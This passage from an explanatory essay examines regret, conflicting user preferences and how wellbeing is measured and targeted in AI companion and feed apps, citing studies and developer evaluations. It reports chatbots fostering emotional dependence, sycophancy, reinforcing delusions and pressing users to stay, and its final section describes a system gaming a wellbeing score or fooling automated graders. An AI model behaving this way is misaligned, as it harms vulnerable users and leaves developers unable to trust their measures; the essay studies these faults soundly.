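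People most regretted opening an app without a specific goal, followed by opening one to browse social media. They least regretted opening one to get something done. One participant explained that looking at Facebook felt fine as a deliberate break, but not as a way to put off another task. Within social media apps, people were most likely to regret viewing recommended posts and comments. When they opened such an app to communicate with someone, they ended up doing something else more than 60% of the time, and they regretted that other use slightly more.

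Intention probably matters for companion apps too. The woman may be glad that she opened the app to talk about her interview, but regret opening it out of habit while waiting for a bus. Whether her regret would resemble that of people messaging friends or people watching recommended videos is less clear, because she writes half the conversation herself, as in messaging, but a system chooses the other half to suit her, as in a feed. With only 17 participants, the study is better evidence of what people regret than of how often they regret it.

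### What is known about companions and AI video?

Few studies directly measure regret among companion users, and the available surveys mostly cover related questions. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) asked people how happy they were with their AI relationship and, if it had ended, why. About a quarter of the people whom Zhang and colleagues followed for a year had stopped using chatbots, but people can quit without regretting their use, for example because they were bored. In the 2025 survey of Character.AI users, some people said that chatbots had done them no harm, while others described losing track of time or talking to a character when they should have been asleep.

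About a third of the chatbot users in *Digital Companionship* (2025) reported negative consequences, including shame about their AI relationships. Others had used their chatbots to make changes they had struggled to make alone. The same person can experience both, so the number of people who report a harm doesn't show how many regret starting.

Recruitment is another problem. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) recruited participants from Reddit communities where people discuss their AI companions, and acknowledges that this may miss people who use them privately. Others are unlikely to hear about any regret these private users feel.

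Better questions already exist for social media. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) asked participants every evening for a week how much they regretted their phone use, whether they had spent more time than they intended, and how meaningful the time was. Separate questions are useful because the answers can differ. The woman might stay up ninety minutes too late, find the conversation meaningful, and regret only the timing.

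AI-video feeds nearly had a public test of regret. When OpenAI launched Sora, Sam Altman said that most users, looking back over six months, should feel that the app had made their lives better, The Decoder reported. He said that if they didn't, OpenAI would make significant changes, and would close the service if it couldn't fix the problem. News of the closure came almost exactly six months later (Reece, 2026), but Axios attributed it to a narrower company focus and a shortage of computing power. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever asked users if Sora had made their lives better.

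The question was good because it asked people to compare their lives with and without the app, but the result would have depended on who answered. Suppose 100 people join, 40 leave because they regret the time they spent, and 45 of the remaining 60 think their lives are better. A survey of current users would find 75% approval, although only 45% of those who joined approved. Even if most of the people who joined approved, a large minority could still wish they had never opened the app.

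### How reliable is regret as evidence?

Hindsight makes people judge a choice by its result. The woman will probably regret the late night if she oversleeps and misses a second interview, but she may not if the company cancels the interview, even though she made the same choice with the same information. Guo and colleagues distinguish regret about an outcome from regret about how one decided, and deliberately left their question open to both. Only the second kind helps much in judging whether an app led her into a bad decision.

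Guo and colleagues cite research showing that people regret their actions more in the short term and their failures to act more in the long term. An evening survey might therefore record the woman's irritation at a wasted hour, but not her regret, ten years later, about the friends she stopped calling. When an app displaces friends, this later regret may matter more.

Social disapproval can make people report regret that they wouldn't otherwise feel. Teenage companion users in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) worried that others would treat them as morally lesser for relying on AI. Someone with that worry may say she regrets a late night with her companion because she thinks a sensible person would, or she may hide her regret to avoid admitting that her critics were right. Researchers could compare her answers with those of people who stayed up equally late with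 a novel. More regret about the companion might reflect stigma, but it might also mean that the novel was more rewarding. The shame is unpleasant in either case, but it gives her a reason to want less judgement from her friends as well as a better app.

Users' mood when they are asked can raise or lower the regret they report. After a miserable day, almost anything may seem like a waste of time, and the bad day may also be why they opened the app. Users asked immediately after a session may still be enjoying the story, and so report less regret than they will feel later. Guo and colleagues asked in the evening partly to give people time to reflect, but someone who used the app at midnight would probably not be asked about it until the following evening, when the worst of the tiredness might have passed. Asking the same people at several random times would average out some of these effects.

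Changed standards are the hardest problem, because a system may alter the judgement that researchers are trying to measure. Bob, the imaginary man who became a conspiracy theorist, would have reported regret after his first exposure only if he had kept his old opinions. Something similar happened to the Claude users who adopted false beliefs and went on approving of their conversations. Standards can also change for reasons unrelated to the product. For example, people may come to regret years of harmless romantic stories after joining a strict church, or regret having felt guilty about such stories after leaving one.

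Whether users report regret can depend on when researchers ask. Someone who ended a marriage over an imaginary conspiracy may report no regret while she still believes in it, but if she recovers, she may regret ending the marriage for the rest of her life.

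## Which of a person's preferences should count?

The same person can give researchers different answers about regret at different times of day. Suppose Martin, who lives alone, talks to an AI partner until 2 a.m. most nights. At noon, tired at his desk, he says he wants to stop at 11 p.m. That night he carries on past 11, and at midnight he says he was wrong at noon, because these conversations are the best part of his day and he was too tired to remember that. To judge whether the app harms Martin by his own standards, we have to decide which of his standards to use.

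### What his conduct shows

One answer is to ignore what Martin says and infer his preferences from what he does. He stays up, so he prefers staying up. Economists call these revealed preferences. Their appeal is that they don't depend on anyone else's opinion of how Martin should spend his evenings.

Machine learning often relies on a looser version that allows for mistakes, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. The probability that a person makes a choice rises with the value of that choice to them:

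probability of a choice ∝ exp(*k* × value of the choice)

The number *k* measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At 0 they choose at random, and at very high values they are almost never wrong. If Martin stays up on nine nights out of ten and *k* is 1, then in the model staying up must be worth about 2.2 (the natural logarithm of 9) more to him than stopping, and the night he stops counts as random error.

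But the same record also fits an absurd model in which *k* is −1, so that Martin tends to pick whatever is worse for him, and staying is worth 2.2 less than stopping. This model predicts the same behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result showing that even a preference for simpler models can't rule out such explanations, so a system that learns only from Martin's choices has to assume something about how they relate to what is good for him.

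A person's choices can also conflict. If the app has a lock, Martin might set it at noon and switch it off at eleven that night. The philosopher Daniel Hausman (2023) calls revealed preference theory "completely untenable". He defines a preference as a person's overall comparative judgement of the options. On that definition, both Martin's late nights on the app and what he says at lunch are evidence of what he prefers.

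### The desire he wants to act on

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt looked instead at people's attitudes to their own desires. In the lecture notes *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, Sider defines a first-order desire as a desire to do something, and a person's will as the desire that produces action. A second-order volition is a wish that a particular desire be one's will. At eleven Martin wants both to talk and to sleep, and he acts on the desire to talk. At noon he wants the desire to sleep to be the one he acts on.

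If Martin still wanted that while he was typing, he would resemble Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who takes a drug but regards the force that moves him as alien. Frankfurt's theory explains how someone can act on his own desire but against his own will, which a record of his conduct could never show. At midnight, though, Martin's second-order volitions have reversed along with his other preferences. He is glad that he acted on the desire to talk, and would happily be rid of his worries about sleep.

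Critics also ask why a desire should have more authority just because it is about another desire. Martin's noon wish might come from a magazine article about sleep that he half believes. Asking whether he wants to have that wish leads to a third level of desire, and then a fourth. Frankfurt later answered that this series ends when a person is wholehearted, meaning settled on a desire with no urge to reconsider it. Martin isn't wholehearted, but a company could make him so by having his partner talk him out of his worries. Frankfurt was also explaining free will, not wellbeing, and a wholehearted smoker may smoke freely and still get ill.

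### What a better-informed Martin would advise

Ideal-advisor theories ask what a person would want if he knew enough and reasoned well. The best-known version comes from Peter Railton's 1986 essay "Moral Realism", quoted in the blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007). Railton imagines giving a person, A, complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, and faultless reasoning about how to achieve his ends. The improved person, A+, then says what he would want A to want in A's actual situation.

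That last step matters because what suits an ideal person may not suit the real one. A fully informed Martin would not need a sleep diary, because he would already know what it contained, but he might still want the real Martin to keep one.

*An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) summarises Railton's view that natural facts determine what is good for a person, whatever that person's opinion. Martin could therefore be wrong about what is good for him at both noon and midnight. His advisor would know how he sleeps after three hours on his phone, and whether he would ring a friend if he stopped earlier. The advisor might advise him to stop at half past eleven on weekdays and at two on Fridays.

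Information matters most when a desire rests on a mistake. *On the limits of idealized values* gives the example of Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy but doesn't know that it is a robot without consciousness. Suppose Martin stays up because he thinks his partner spends the night missing him, when the software does nothing until his next message. Learning this would remove one of his reasons to stay up. If he already knows it and enjoys talking to her anyway, telling him would not change his reasons.

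The blog post *Ideal Decisions* (2005) raises a more basic question. Is sleep good for Martin because his ideal self would choose it, or would his ideal self choose it because it is good for him? If the second is true, his ideal self's choice is useful evidence that sleep is good for him, but something else has to explain why it is.

Reflection may also have no single destination. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden discuss how the statistician Leonard Savage changed his mind about two pairs of gambles:

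| Pair | Safer gamble | Riskier gamble | Savage's first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $500,000 for certain | 10% chance of $2.5 million, 89% of $500,000, 1% of nothing | Safer |
| Two | 11% chance of $500,000 | 10% chance of $2.5 million | Riskier |

Together these choices broke the rules of Savage's own theory of rational decisions. He rewrote the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets and noticed that, within each pair, 89 tickets paid the same whichever gamble he took. Considering only the other 11, he preferred the safer gamble, so he reversed his choice in the second pair. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden accept that he was free to do this, but see no reason to think that this sequence of reflections led to the only correct answer. If he had trusted his second choice more, he could have reversed the first. Martin might likewise settle on different bedtimes, given the same facts, depending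 on whether he starts from his miserable afternoons or his empty flat.

A defender of ideal advisors can limit the theory to cases where all reasonable routes lead to the same advice. If every such route leads Martin to reject staying up until five before work, an app that keeps him up that late is bad for him, even if different routes lead to different answers about whether he should go to bed at eleven or two.

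### Which choices to trust

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, build a theory of welfare on agreement of this kind, but use choices instead of reflection. They separate the options from what they call ancillary conditions, such as the time of the decision or the way someone describes the options. These conditions may affect a choice, but they are not part of what the person gets. One option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. Suppose Martin can settle his stopping time either at noon or at eleven that night:

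| Options | Choice at noon | Choice at 11 p.m. | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 p.m. or 2 a.m. | 11 p.m. | 2 a.m. | None |
| 11 p.m. or 5 a.m. | 11 p.m. | 11 p.m. | 11 p.m. is better |
| 2 a.m. or 5 a.m. | 2 a.m. | 2 a.m. | 2 a.m. is better |

The rule condemns five in the morning without overruling any choice that Martin makes. It doesn't choose between eleven and two.

Economists often explain such reversals with a model in which people multiply the value of everything in the future by a fraction, *β*. Suppose Martin values a late conversation at 6 and the next day's tiredness at −8, and *β* is 0.5. Any further discount for a single day's delay is small enough to ignore.

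value of staying up, judged at 11 p.m. = 6 − 0.5 × 8 = 2

value of staying up, judged at noon = 0.5 × (6 − 8) = −1

Many economists then drop *β* when they assess welfare, which gives 6 − 8 = −2 and favours noon. But the arithmetic only describes the reversal and can't show that *β* is a mistake.

Bernheim and Rangel give a reason to favour each choice. Martin may choose better at noon because distance from the reward protects him from lapses of self-control, or he may choose better at eleven because people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them and overthink it from far away. Asking him in advance which choice should count doesn't help, because that answer would also be made at a distance. We would then need a reason to count that answer, and so on without end.

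We also can't settle which preference should count by asking which one a person holds most of the time. For most of the day Martin wants to stop at eleven, but he only has to decide at night. An unusual moment may also be the best one for deciding, since he might see his life more clearly on one quiet Sunday walk than in fifty tired lunch breaks.

Bernheim and Rangel prefer to disregard a choice when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only left, but this doesn't show that they want to be hit by a car. Bernheim and Rangel argue that addiction involves a similar mistake, because repeated use disrupts the brain's system for predicting rewards, so that cues linked to the drug make people misjudge how rewarding it will be. They therefore trust choices that addicts make away from those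 cues, including commitments made in advance.

This supports Martin's noon preference, but the argument depends on evidence. His choice at eleven would be suspect if a message from his partner made him expect more pleasure than he got from the conversation. Researchers could ask him at eleven how much he expected to enjoy the next hour, then ask at midnight how much he had enjoyed it. They should test his noon predictions of tiredness in the same way. In the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, some participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which makes such errors plausible. But Kirk and colleagues did not compare participants' predictions with their experience. If Martin's predictions were accurate at both times, the conflict between his preferences would remain.

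### Is there a hidden preference to find?

Many behavioural economists assume that people have consistent underlying preferences, and that their choices are inconsistent because of lapses of attention, knowledge or self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden call the imagined owner of these preferences the inner rational agent, and argue that psychology gives no reason to believe that such an agent exists.

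"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" describes an imaginary man called Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is more prominent on a cafeteria counter. It compares him with SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but perfect information, reasoning and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly what fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If those facts don't determine which is worth more, he makes no reasoning error by taking whichever is more prominent. Removing every error from Joe's thinking might therefore leave his choices as inconsistent as before.

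Hausman replied that people's preferences are sometimes obvious without any appeal to an inner agent. If Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, he prefers fruit. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) answer in *'On the Econ within'* that Joe may also value small pleasures and think that people can be too faithful to their resolutions. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but he might also have regretted the fruit in the cafeteria if he had left his money at home and could afford nothing else. Asking which situation represents his true self doesn't help, because his idea of his true self may also depend on the situation. Martin, locked out at eleven, might likewise lie awake regretting that he set the lock.

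Ordinary people don't clearly favour self-control over spontaneity. In *Taking the New Year's Resolution Test seriously*, Grubiak and colleagues asked people to judge self-control (holding oneself to long-term goals) and spontaneity (leaving room to respond to events). Judgements favouring spontaneity were about as frequent and as strong as those favouring self-control. In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles*, Sugden (2017) argues that people genuinely want others to steer their choices in far fewer cases than advocates of such steering suppose.

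A stronger defence of hidden preferences requires only that a person's attitudes fit together. Suppose Martin intends to be rested for work and believes both that he must stop at eleven to be rested and that stopping is up to him. If he doesn't intend to stop, his attitudes clash, whatever mental process produced them. His corrected preferences are the ones he would have after the smallest change that removed the clash. This account doesn't require an inner agent. But Martin could remove the clash either by intending to stop or by giving up on being rested, and it isn't obvious which change is smaller.

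Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden concede that a model of two competing systems in the mind may be reasonable for drug users who repeatedly try to quit and fail. Martin's history therefore matters. If on forty nights he has resolved to stop at eleven, taken steps to do it and failed, there is much better reason to favour his preference at noon than if he only grumbles about his bedtime whenever he is tired.

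Sugden instead proposes judging arrangements by the opportunities they give people, without asking what anyone truly prefers. An app would do well on this test if Martin could leave at any time, set limits or none, and take his chat history elsewhere. The test avoids having to choose between his preferences at noon and at midnight. But an app could offer all these options and still have his AI partner plead with him whenever he tried to use one.

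### When he comes to approve

Suppose that a year later Martin says at both noon and midnight that two in the morning suits him. His conduct, his second-order desires and all his choices now agree. Of the four accounts, only the ideal advisor account might still give grounds for objecting.

His agreement could have very different causes. He may have found that he copes well on less sleep and that these conversations matter more to him than he used to admit. Or his friends may have stopped inviting him out because he always refused, so he now has nothing else to do in the evening. He would be equally sincere in both cases. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who argued that people's preferences adapt to what is available to them. Unlike learning, getting used to a poorer set of options doesn't make a preference better informed.

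If we judge by Martin's earlier preferences, we protect his original resolution, and a company would gain nothing by wearing it down. But we would also have to condemn changes he has good reason to welcome. A man who hated opera at thirty and loves it at forty has no duty to avoid it because he once disliked it.

Judging by the later Martin's preferences respects the person who has to live this life and knows most about it. But it would excuse any product that left its users content, however it did so. Combining the judgements of his earlier and later selves requires deciding how much each one counts. If every month counts equally, twelve contented months outweigh one reluctant month, so a company could justify its product just by waiting for the user to be content long enough. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that combining judgements in this way treats a person as a collection of moments and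 ignores what makes him one person.

The remaining possibility is to judge how the change came about. This means asking whether Martin knew that the app was trained to keep him using it longer in the evenings, whether it changed his mind by telling him something true or by making his alternatives worse, and whether he could have gone back. Nobody has a general rule for separating legitimate from illegitimate influence, and most people's tastes have causes they never chose, such as their parents' record collection. A dubious process can also turn out well, as when a friend tricks someone into a first dance class that they end up enjoying.

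Even so, history is the most useful of these tests for media that learn from their users, because a company can't pass it merely by making people content. Martin could apply it without a complete account of where his tastes came from. He could spend a few weeks without the app, see friends he had lost touch with, and then answer the question again. If he still chose two in the morning, his approval would count for more. The break might also change his tastes, so his answer would be good evidence but not proof.

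### Building for noon and midnight

Designers have to choose before philosophers agree, because doing nothing at eleven puts Martin's preference to carry on first. One remedy is a binding limit that he sets in advance. For example, he could set a lock at noon that he couldn't remove until the next day. Schelling (1980) opens *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command* with a similar case from the *Odyssey*, in which Circe warns Odysseus about the Sirens and tells him to have his men tie him to the mast.

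A lock is stronger evidence of what Martin wants than a remark to a colleague, because he gives something up for it. Many social media users choose such limits when researchers offer them. But the lock doesn't prove that his preference at noon is the right one, and it doesn't adjust to what happens later. If Martin's father dies that afternoon, he may badly need to talk at midnight. A twenty-minute delay before the app reopened would let him do so and still stop many impulses. An allowance of three late nights a month would leave some room for spontaneity. In each case Martin sets the limit himself, which makes it easier to justify than one that somebody else imposes.

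The app could instead ask Martin at a calm moment what he wants and act on his answer. But the timing favours one side, since a designer who asks only at noon will hear mostly about tiredness. His answer may also depend on how the app asks. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden point out that people sometimes choose one option but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Martin might choose a night's sleep over a conversation, yet demand more money to give up the conversation. Asking at several times and in several ways would show which of his answers are stable. Where they aren't, the app could use a default that he can easily change, without claiming to have discovered his true preference.

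A more ambitious system would learn Martin's values, such as doing his job well and not being lonely, and work out what they imply. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that preferences of any kind should be the final target. They argue that people construct preferences from values and reasons, and that using a single score assumes people can always trade those values against one another. That assumption is reasonable for buying groceries, where most people can weigh price against quality, but less so for weighing company against health over several years. Ratings are also limited, because a heart on a reply means only that it was a good reply of its kind, not that another hour of such replies would be good for Martin.

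They propose training a general assistant to meet the standards of a good assistant, using the user's preferences as information about how to help. A good assistant, in their sense, admits uncertainty about what the user wants and doesn't pretend to know the answer to a hard choice. It gives the user's values priority over a passing request when the two conflict, and lets those values change without manipulating them. At eleven it might remind Martin of what he said at noon and ask if he still means it. If he says no, it would carry on without pleading or scolding, and perhaps raise the subject again at the weekend.

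Somebody still has to decide what a good assistant does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would leave this to agreement among the people affected, which could be slow and could impose the majority's idea of a sensible bedtime on Martin. Developers would also have to train the system on human judgements. Raters would judge whether a response respects Martin's ability to decide for himself, which is a different question from whether he liked it, even if training on their judgements might seem to bring preferences back in.

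Experiments since 2025 suggest that broad standards such as helpfulness are not enough. When Meta trained models on users' heart reactions, helpfulness fell as the reactions were given more weight, even though every version was also rewarded for helpfulness. Anthropic's preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, did not filter out replies that substituted the AI's judgement for the user's. Developers may have to test for that fault specifically. A narrower standard, such as not pressing departing users to stay, seems achievable, since the wellness app Flourish never did this when De Freitas and colleagues tested it.

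Companion apps raise a further difficulty, because Martin didn't ask for an assistant and may have chosen the app for the romance. A good friend might tell him to go to bed, while a character in a romance might beg him to stay. Developers could let the character stay in role and have the app itself ask Martin, in a plain message outside the fiction, whether he wants to stop.

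## Can wellbeing be measured and made the target?

Whichever of Martin's preferences a company decides to serve, it needs a way to tell whether it is succeeding. The available measures can give conflicting results even for a single evening. Suppose the woman with the companion app stays up until half past twelve again.

If she taps a heart on a reply at midnight, the company learns cheaply that she liked the reply, but only at that moment.

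The app could instead ask her at lunch the next day whether the conversation was worth her time. Facebook has asked users whether individual posts were worth their time, according to *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022). By lunch she knows how tired she is, though hindsight or a bad morning can distort her answer.

Validated scales are questionnaires that researchers have checked against other evidence, such as clinical diagnoses. The World Health Organization's WHO-5 has five statements about the past two weeks, on things like cheerfulness and waking up rested. People score each from 0 to 5, and multiplying the total by 4 gives a result from 0 to 100. The UCLA Loneliness Scale has 20 questions, such as how often someone feels left out, and its scores run from 20 to 80. The questions on both scales are about a user's life, not the app, so her answers can reveal a harm that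 she has never blamed on it. But a new job or a break-up will also change her score, probably by more than the app does.

Behavioural signs come from the usage log, which might show that a user was active after midnight on 14 nights this month. This measure doesn't require users to answer questions, but a nurse who gets home at one in the morning could produce the same log without having a problem.

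Automated grading uses a second AI model to check whether a chatbot did things such as flatter the user or discourage them from seeing friends. A company can grade millions of replies this way and test a chatbot on simulated users before release. But the grades only measure the chatbot's conduct, and a user could still be lonely after a month of faultless replies.

### Reward, limit or check

A company can put a measure into the reward that trains the system, use it to limit a reward for engagement, or check it before release. Suppose a company has tested three versions of an app and found these averages:

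| Version | Minutes a day | WHO-5 | Minutes + 4 × WHO-5 | Minutes + 6 × WHO-5 | Minutes + 8 × WHO-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 30 | 62 | 278 | 402 | 526 |
| Warm | 45 | 60 | 285 | 405 | 525 |
| Clinging | 80 | 54 | 296 | 404 | 512 |

The clinging version scores highest when wellbeing has a weight of 4 in the reward, the warm version at 6 and the plain one at 8. The company has to choose the weight by deciding how many minutes of use a point of wellbeing is worth, and it can't work that out from the test data.

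With a minimum score of 58, the company would choose the most-used version that meets it, the warm one. No amount of extra use could make up for the clinging version's low score. But the plain version's extra two points would not count in its favour, just as Kuaishou's advertising system gave no credit for quality above its threshold.

A wellbeing check before release doesn't shape training directly, so the model has less chance to exploit it. How well the check works depends heavily on what each version is compared with. If a company lets each version score up to 2 points below the previous one, the average wellbeing score could fall from 62 to 54 in four releases, even though every release passed.

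Timing also restricts the choice of measure. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) explain in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that platforms typically decide whether to launch a feature after an experiment of one or two weeks, but judge teams on comparisons lasting six to twelve months. A scale that covers the past fortnight is well suited to the longer comparisons but of little use in launch experiments.

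### How thousands of clicks swamp a monthly survey

Suppose a company tries a clingier style of reply on 10,000 users and leaves another 10,000 on the old style. Each user gets 1,000 replies in a month. The new style raises the share of replies users answer from 90% to 91% and lowers their average WHO-5 score by 1 point. Only one user in 20 completes the monthly survey, so each group supplies 500 scores. The scores have a standard deviation of 20 points across users.

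The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the difference between the groups:

survey: 20 × √(2 / 500) ≈ 1.3 points

replies: √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000,000) ≈ 0.013 percentage points

The true loss of 1 point is smaller than the survey's chance error, so there is about a one-in-five chance that the survey will show a rise. The gain in replies is 75 times its standard error. This ratio overstates the evidence because reactions from the same person are similar, but the gain would still be about seven times its standard error if that similarity cut the effective sample size to a hundredth. The company would see a clear success and no sign of harm.

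The test would need about 6,300 survey answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the loss, which means about 125,000 users in each group at the same response rate. ChatGPT easily has enough users for this, unlike a small companion app. In standard deviations, the loss in this example is half the size of the change in loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found after two weeks without AI, so it is not unrealistically small.

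Using the survey to choose individual replies is harder still, because one answer covers 1,000 replies and doesn't show which mattered. Platforms usually ask about single items instead, then train a model to predict how everyone else would answer. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with real answers.

Weak predictions have little influence on a combined score, even when the formula gives them equal weight. In ordinary regression, the standard deviation of the predictions equals that of the real answers multiplied by the correlation between the two. Suppose a company puts engagement and survey answers on the same scale, predicts them with correlations of 0.6 and 0.2, and gives the two predictions equal weight. If the predictions are uncorrelated with each other, predicted engagement accounts for 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.2²), or 90%, of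 the variance in the final scores. The company can give the survey predictions more weight, but that also magnifies their errors.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys for diagnosis instead. If changes that raise engagement tend to lower survey scores, the company should rely less on engagement for that kind of content. If the two rise together, it can keep learning from engagement data, which is more plentiful.

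### What social media platforms have tried

Cunningham and colleagues based their report on a workshop of 18 people from industry and academia. Of the seven platforms represented, five already used surveys about individual items. The report also describes two experiments on giving weight to signs of quality, such as whether a post was clickbait. When Facebook stopped giving weight to some of these signs in one group's feed, the group was more active after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time fell by 0.5% within three weeks but rose above the comparison group's after three months.

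Short tests can therefore reject changes that suit users better in the long run. But both companies measured use, and people may use a product more without being better off. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that changes to ranking seldom affect satisfaction or wellbeing enough for a typical experiment to detect.

TikTok's *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) is one of the more detailed published accounts of survey-based ranking. It describes two surveys in the app's feed. One asked users whether they liked the videos they had just watched, and the other asked whether a video was suitable for TikTok. Because some people answer surveys far more readily than others, the company gave more weight to answers from people who were less likely to reply. An answer from someone with a 10% chance of replying counted ten times, and one from someone with a 50% chance counted twice. A model then predicted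 each possible answer, and the ranking formula added the weighted predictions to its scores for likes, follows and so on.

After TikTok launched the system, reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57% and survey answers calling a video inappropriate by 2.06%. These are relative changes, so if 5% of answers had called a video inappropriate before, about 4.9% would afterwards. The surveys measure displeasure with particular videos, so someone who stays up until two in the morning enjoying every clip would report nothing for the system to correct.

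### How chatbots treat users who may depend on them

The best-known measure of this kind comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which describes emotional reliance as a concerning pattern of use, such as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, an updated GPT-5 followed company policy 97% of the time according to OpenAI's automated grading, compared with 50% for the version from two months earlier.

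Such a large jump is weak evidence about ordinary chats. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found 42% fewer undesirable replies, a smaller improvement. The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of judgements across all the mental health topics.

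A reply can also meet one standard while failing another. In OpenAI's example of a good answer, the chatbot tells a user who prefers AI to people that they deserve human connection too, then asks what makes talking to it feel easier or better. Platformer objected that the question keeps the conversation going by inviting a compliment.

That reply would probably fail a stricter test in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026). The study used one language model to play teenagers and adults in conversations of up to six turns with ten recent models, and another to judge the results against 809 criteria. The ten models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant conversations, but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1%. They avoided harmful behaviours linked to emotional dependence in 35.0%. Only one conversation in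 60 met the criterion of not encouraging the user to come back or carry on.

Reviewers judged that 71% of a sample of the simulated users put significant or extreme pressure on the model, so the rates don't show how often ordinary users meet such behaviour. The gaps between models are more informative, because every model faced the same scenarios. On criteria about social relationships, the best model avoided harmful behaviour 83.3% of the time and the worst 17.3%, so developers evidently have considerable control over this behaviour.

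AI models have improved over time in tests that simulate users in crisis. In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 versions of AI models. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. However, few lonely users are in such a crisis. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) announced a test that also covers everyday stress and difficult relationships.

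### Turning the measures into training and release decisions

Anthropic has used automated grading as a training signal. The company's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude what to do in their lives. The graders found sycophancy in 9% of all these conversations and in 25% of those about relationships. Relationship questions made up 12% of the total, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic conversations. Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when users pushed back, and users pushed back most often over relationships.

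Anthropic then wrote artificial requests for relationship advice that imitated this pushback. Claude produced two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded how well they followed the company's constitution, its document on how Claude should behave. Anthropic tested its new models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, with the earlier replies presented as the new models' own. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship advice, and also improved on other subjects.

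This is the clearest sign so far that a developer can train against a specific fault without waiting for users to complain. Anthropic cautions that much else changed between the two models, so it can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training. It also graded only transcripts, so it doesn't know whether anyone's relationships improved.

OpenAI uses its measure as a check. In November 2025, with GPT-5.1, it added emotional reliance to its pre-release safety tests. By August 2026 it was also simulating long conversations in which the user adapts to the chatbot. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that 96.1% of messages from GPT-5.6 Sol, the version for Plus and Pro subscribers, met the standard on emotional reliance, down from 98.9% for the previous ChatGPT model. OpenAI did not count this drop as statistically significant. The share that met the standard on self-harm fell from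 96.7% to 90.1%, which was a statistically significant change.

OpenAI released the model anyway because undesirable replies had not increased in tests with real users, and it said it would investigate the discrepancy. That may have been reasonable, since the simulated conversations are deliberately hard, but a check protects users only if a bad result can stop a release.

OpenAI's later *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an improvement on emotional reliance in its tests for under-18s, and says that the model should not encourage dependency-forming relationships at any age. But Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, tested ChatGPT for Teens and found that promised safeguards were not working.

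Companies can use these benchmarks to check whether a chatbot behaves as experts think it should. It is largely unknown whether such behaviour leaves people better off months later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the evidence on AI and mental health as limited by small samples and a lack of long-term studies.

### Do break reminders help?

There is hardly any published evidence on whether break reminders work in chatbots. OpenAI added them for long sessions in 2025, and its announcement gives test results for the model's replies but none for the reminders.

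Eom and colleagues doubt that warnings will do much, because a warning assumes that an informed user will choose to stop. The 20 long-term companion users they interviewed recognised risks and carried on. But interviews with such committed users can't show how a reminder affects someone who has merely lost track of time.

Usage limits have better support, since daily limits reduced people's social media use in an experiment by Allcott and colleagues. But those limits were hard to override, whereas the woman with the companion app could dismiss a reminder in a second. Offering a limit may not be enough either, because Allcott's participants had researchers to guide them, and Cunningham and colleagues report that few people use the feed controls that platforms give them.

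A company could easily exaggerate the effect of its reminders. If 12% of users close the app within five minutes of seeing one, but 10% would have closed it anyway, only 2% left because of the reminder, and some of those may come back ten minutes later. A fair trial would randomly assign people to no reminder, a reminder at a bedtime they had chosen, or an app lock at that time, then compare their sleep and wellbeing after several months. It should also record what the character does after the reminder, because a plea to stay could cancel out the effect.

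### Objections to making wellbeing the target

A system rewarded for a high wellbeing score may learn to raise the score without helping anyone. It could generate especially cheerful media just before the survey. It could also drive unhappy people away, which would raise the average among those who stayed even though nobody felt better.

Automated graders can be misled too. In one ImpactBench conversation, Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote that it lacked human empathy but also called itself a "more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation". A grader that checked only for that disclosure would have passed it.

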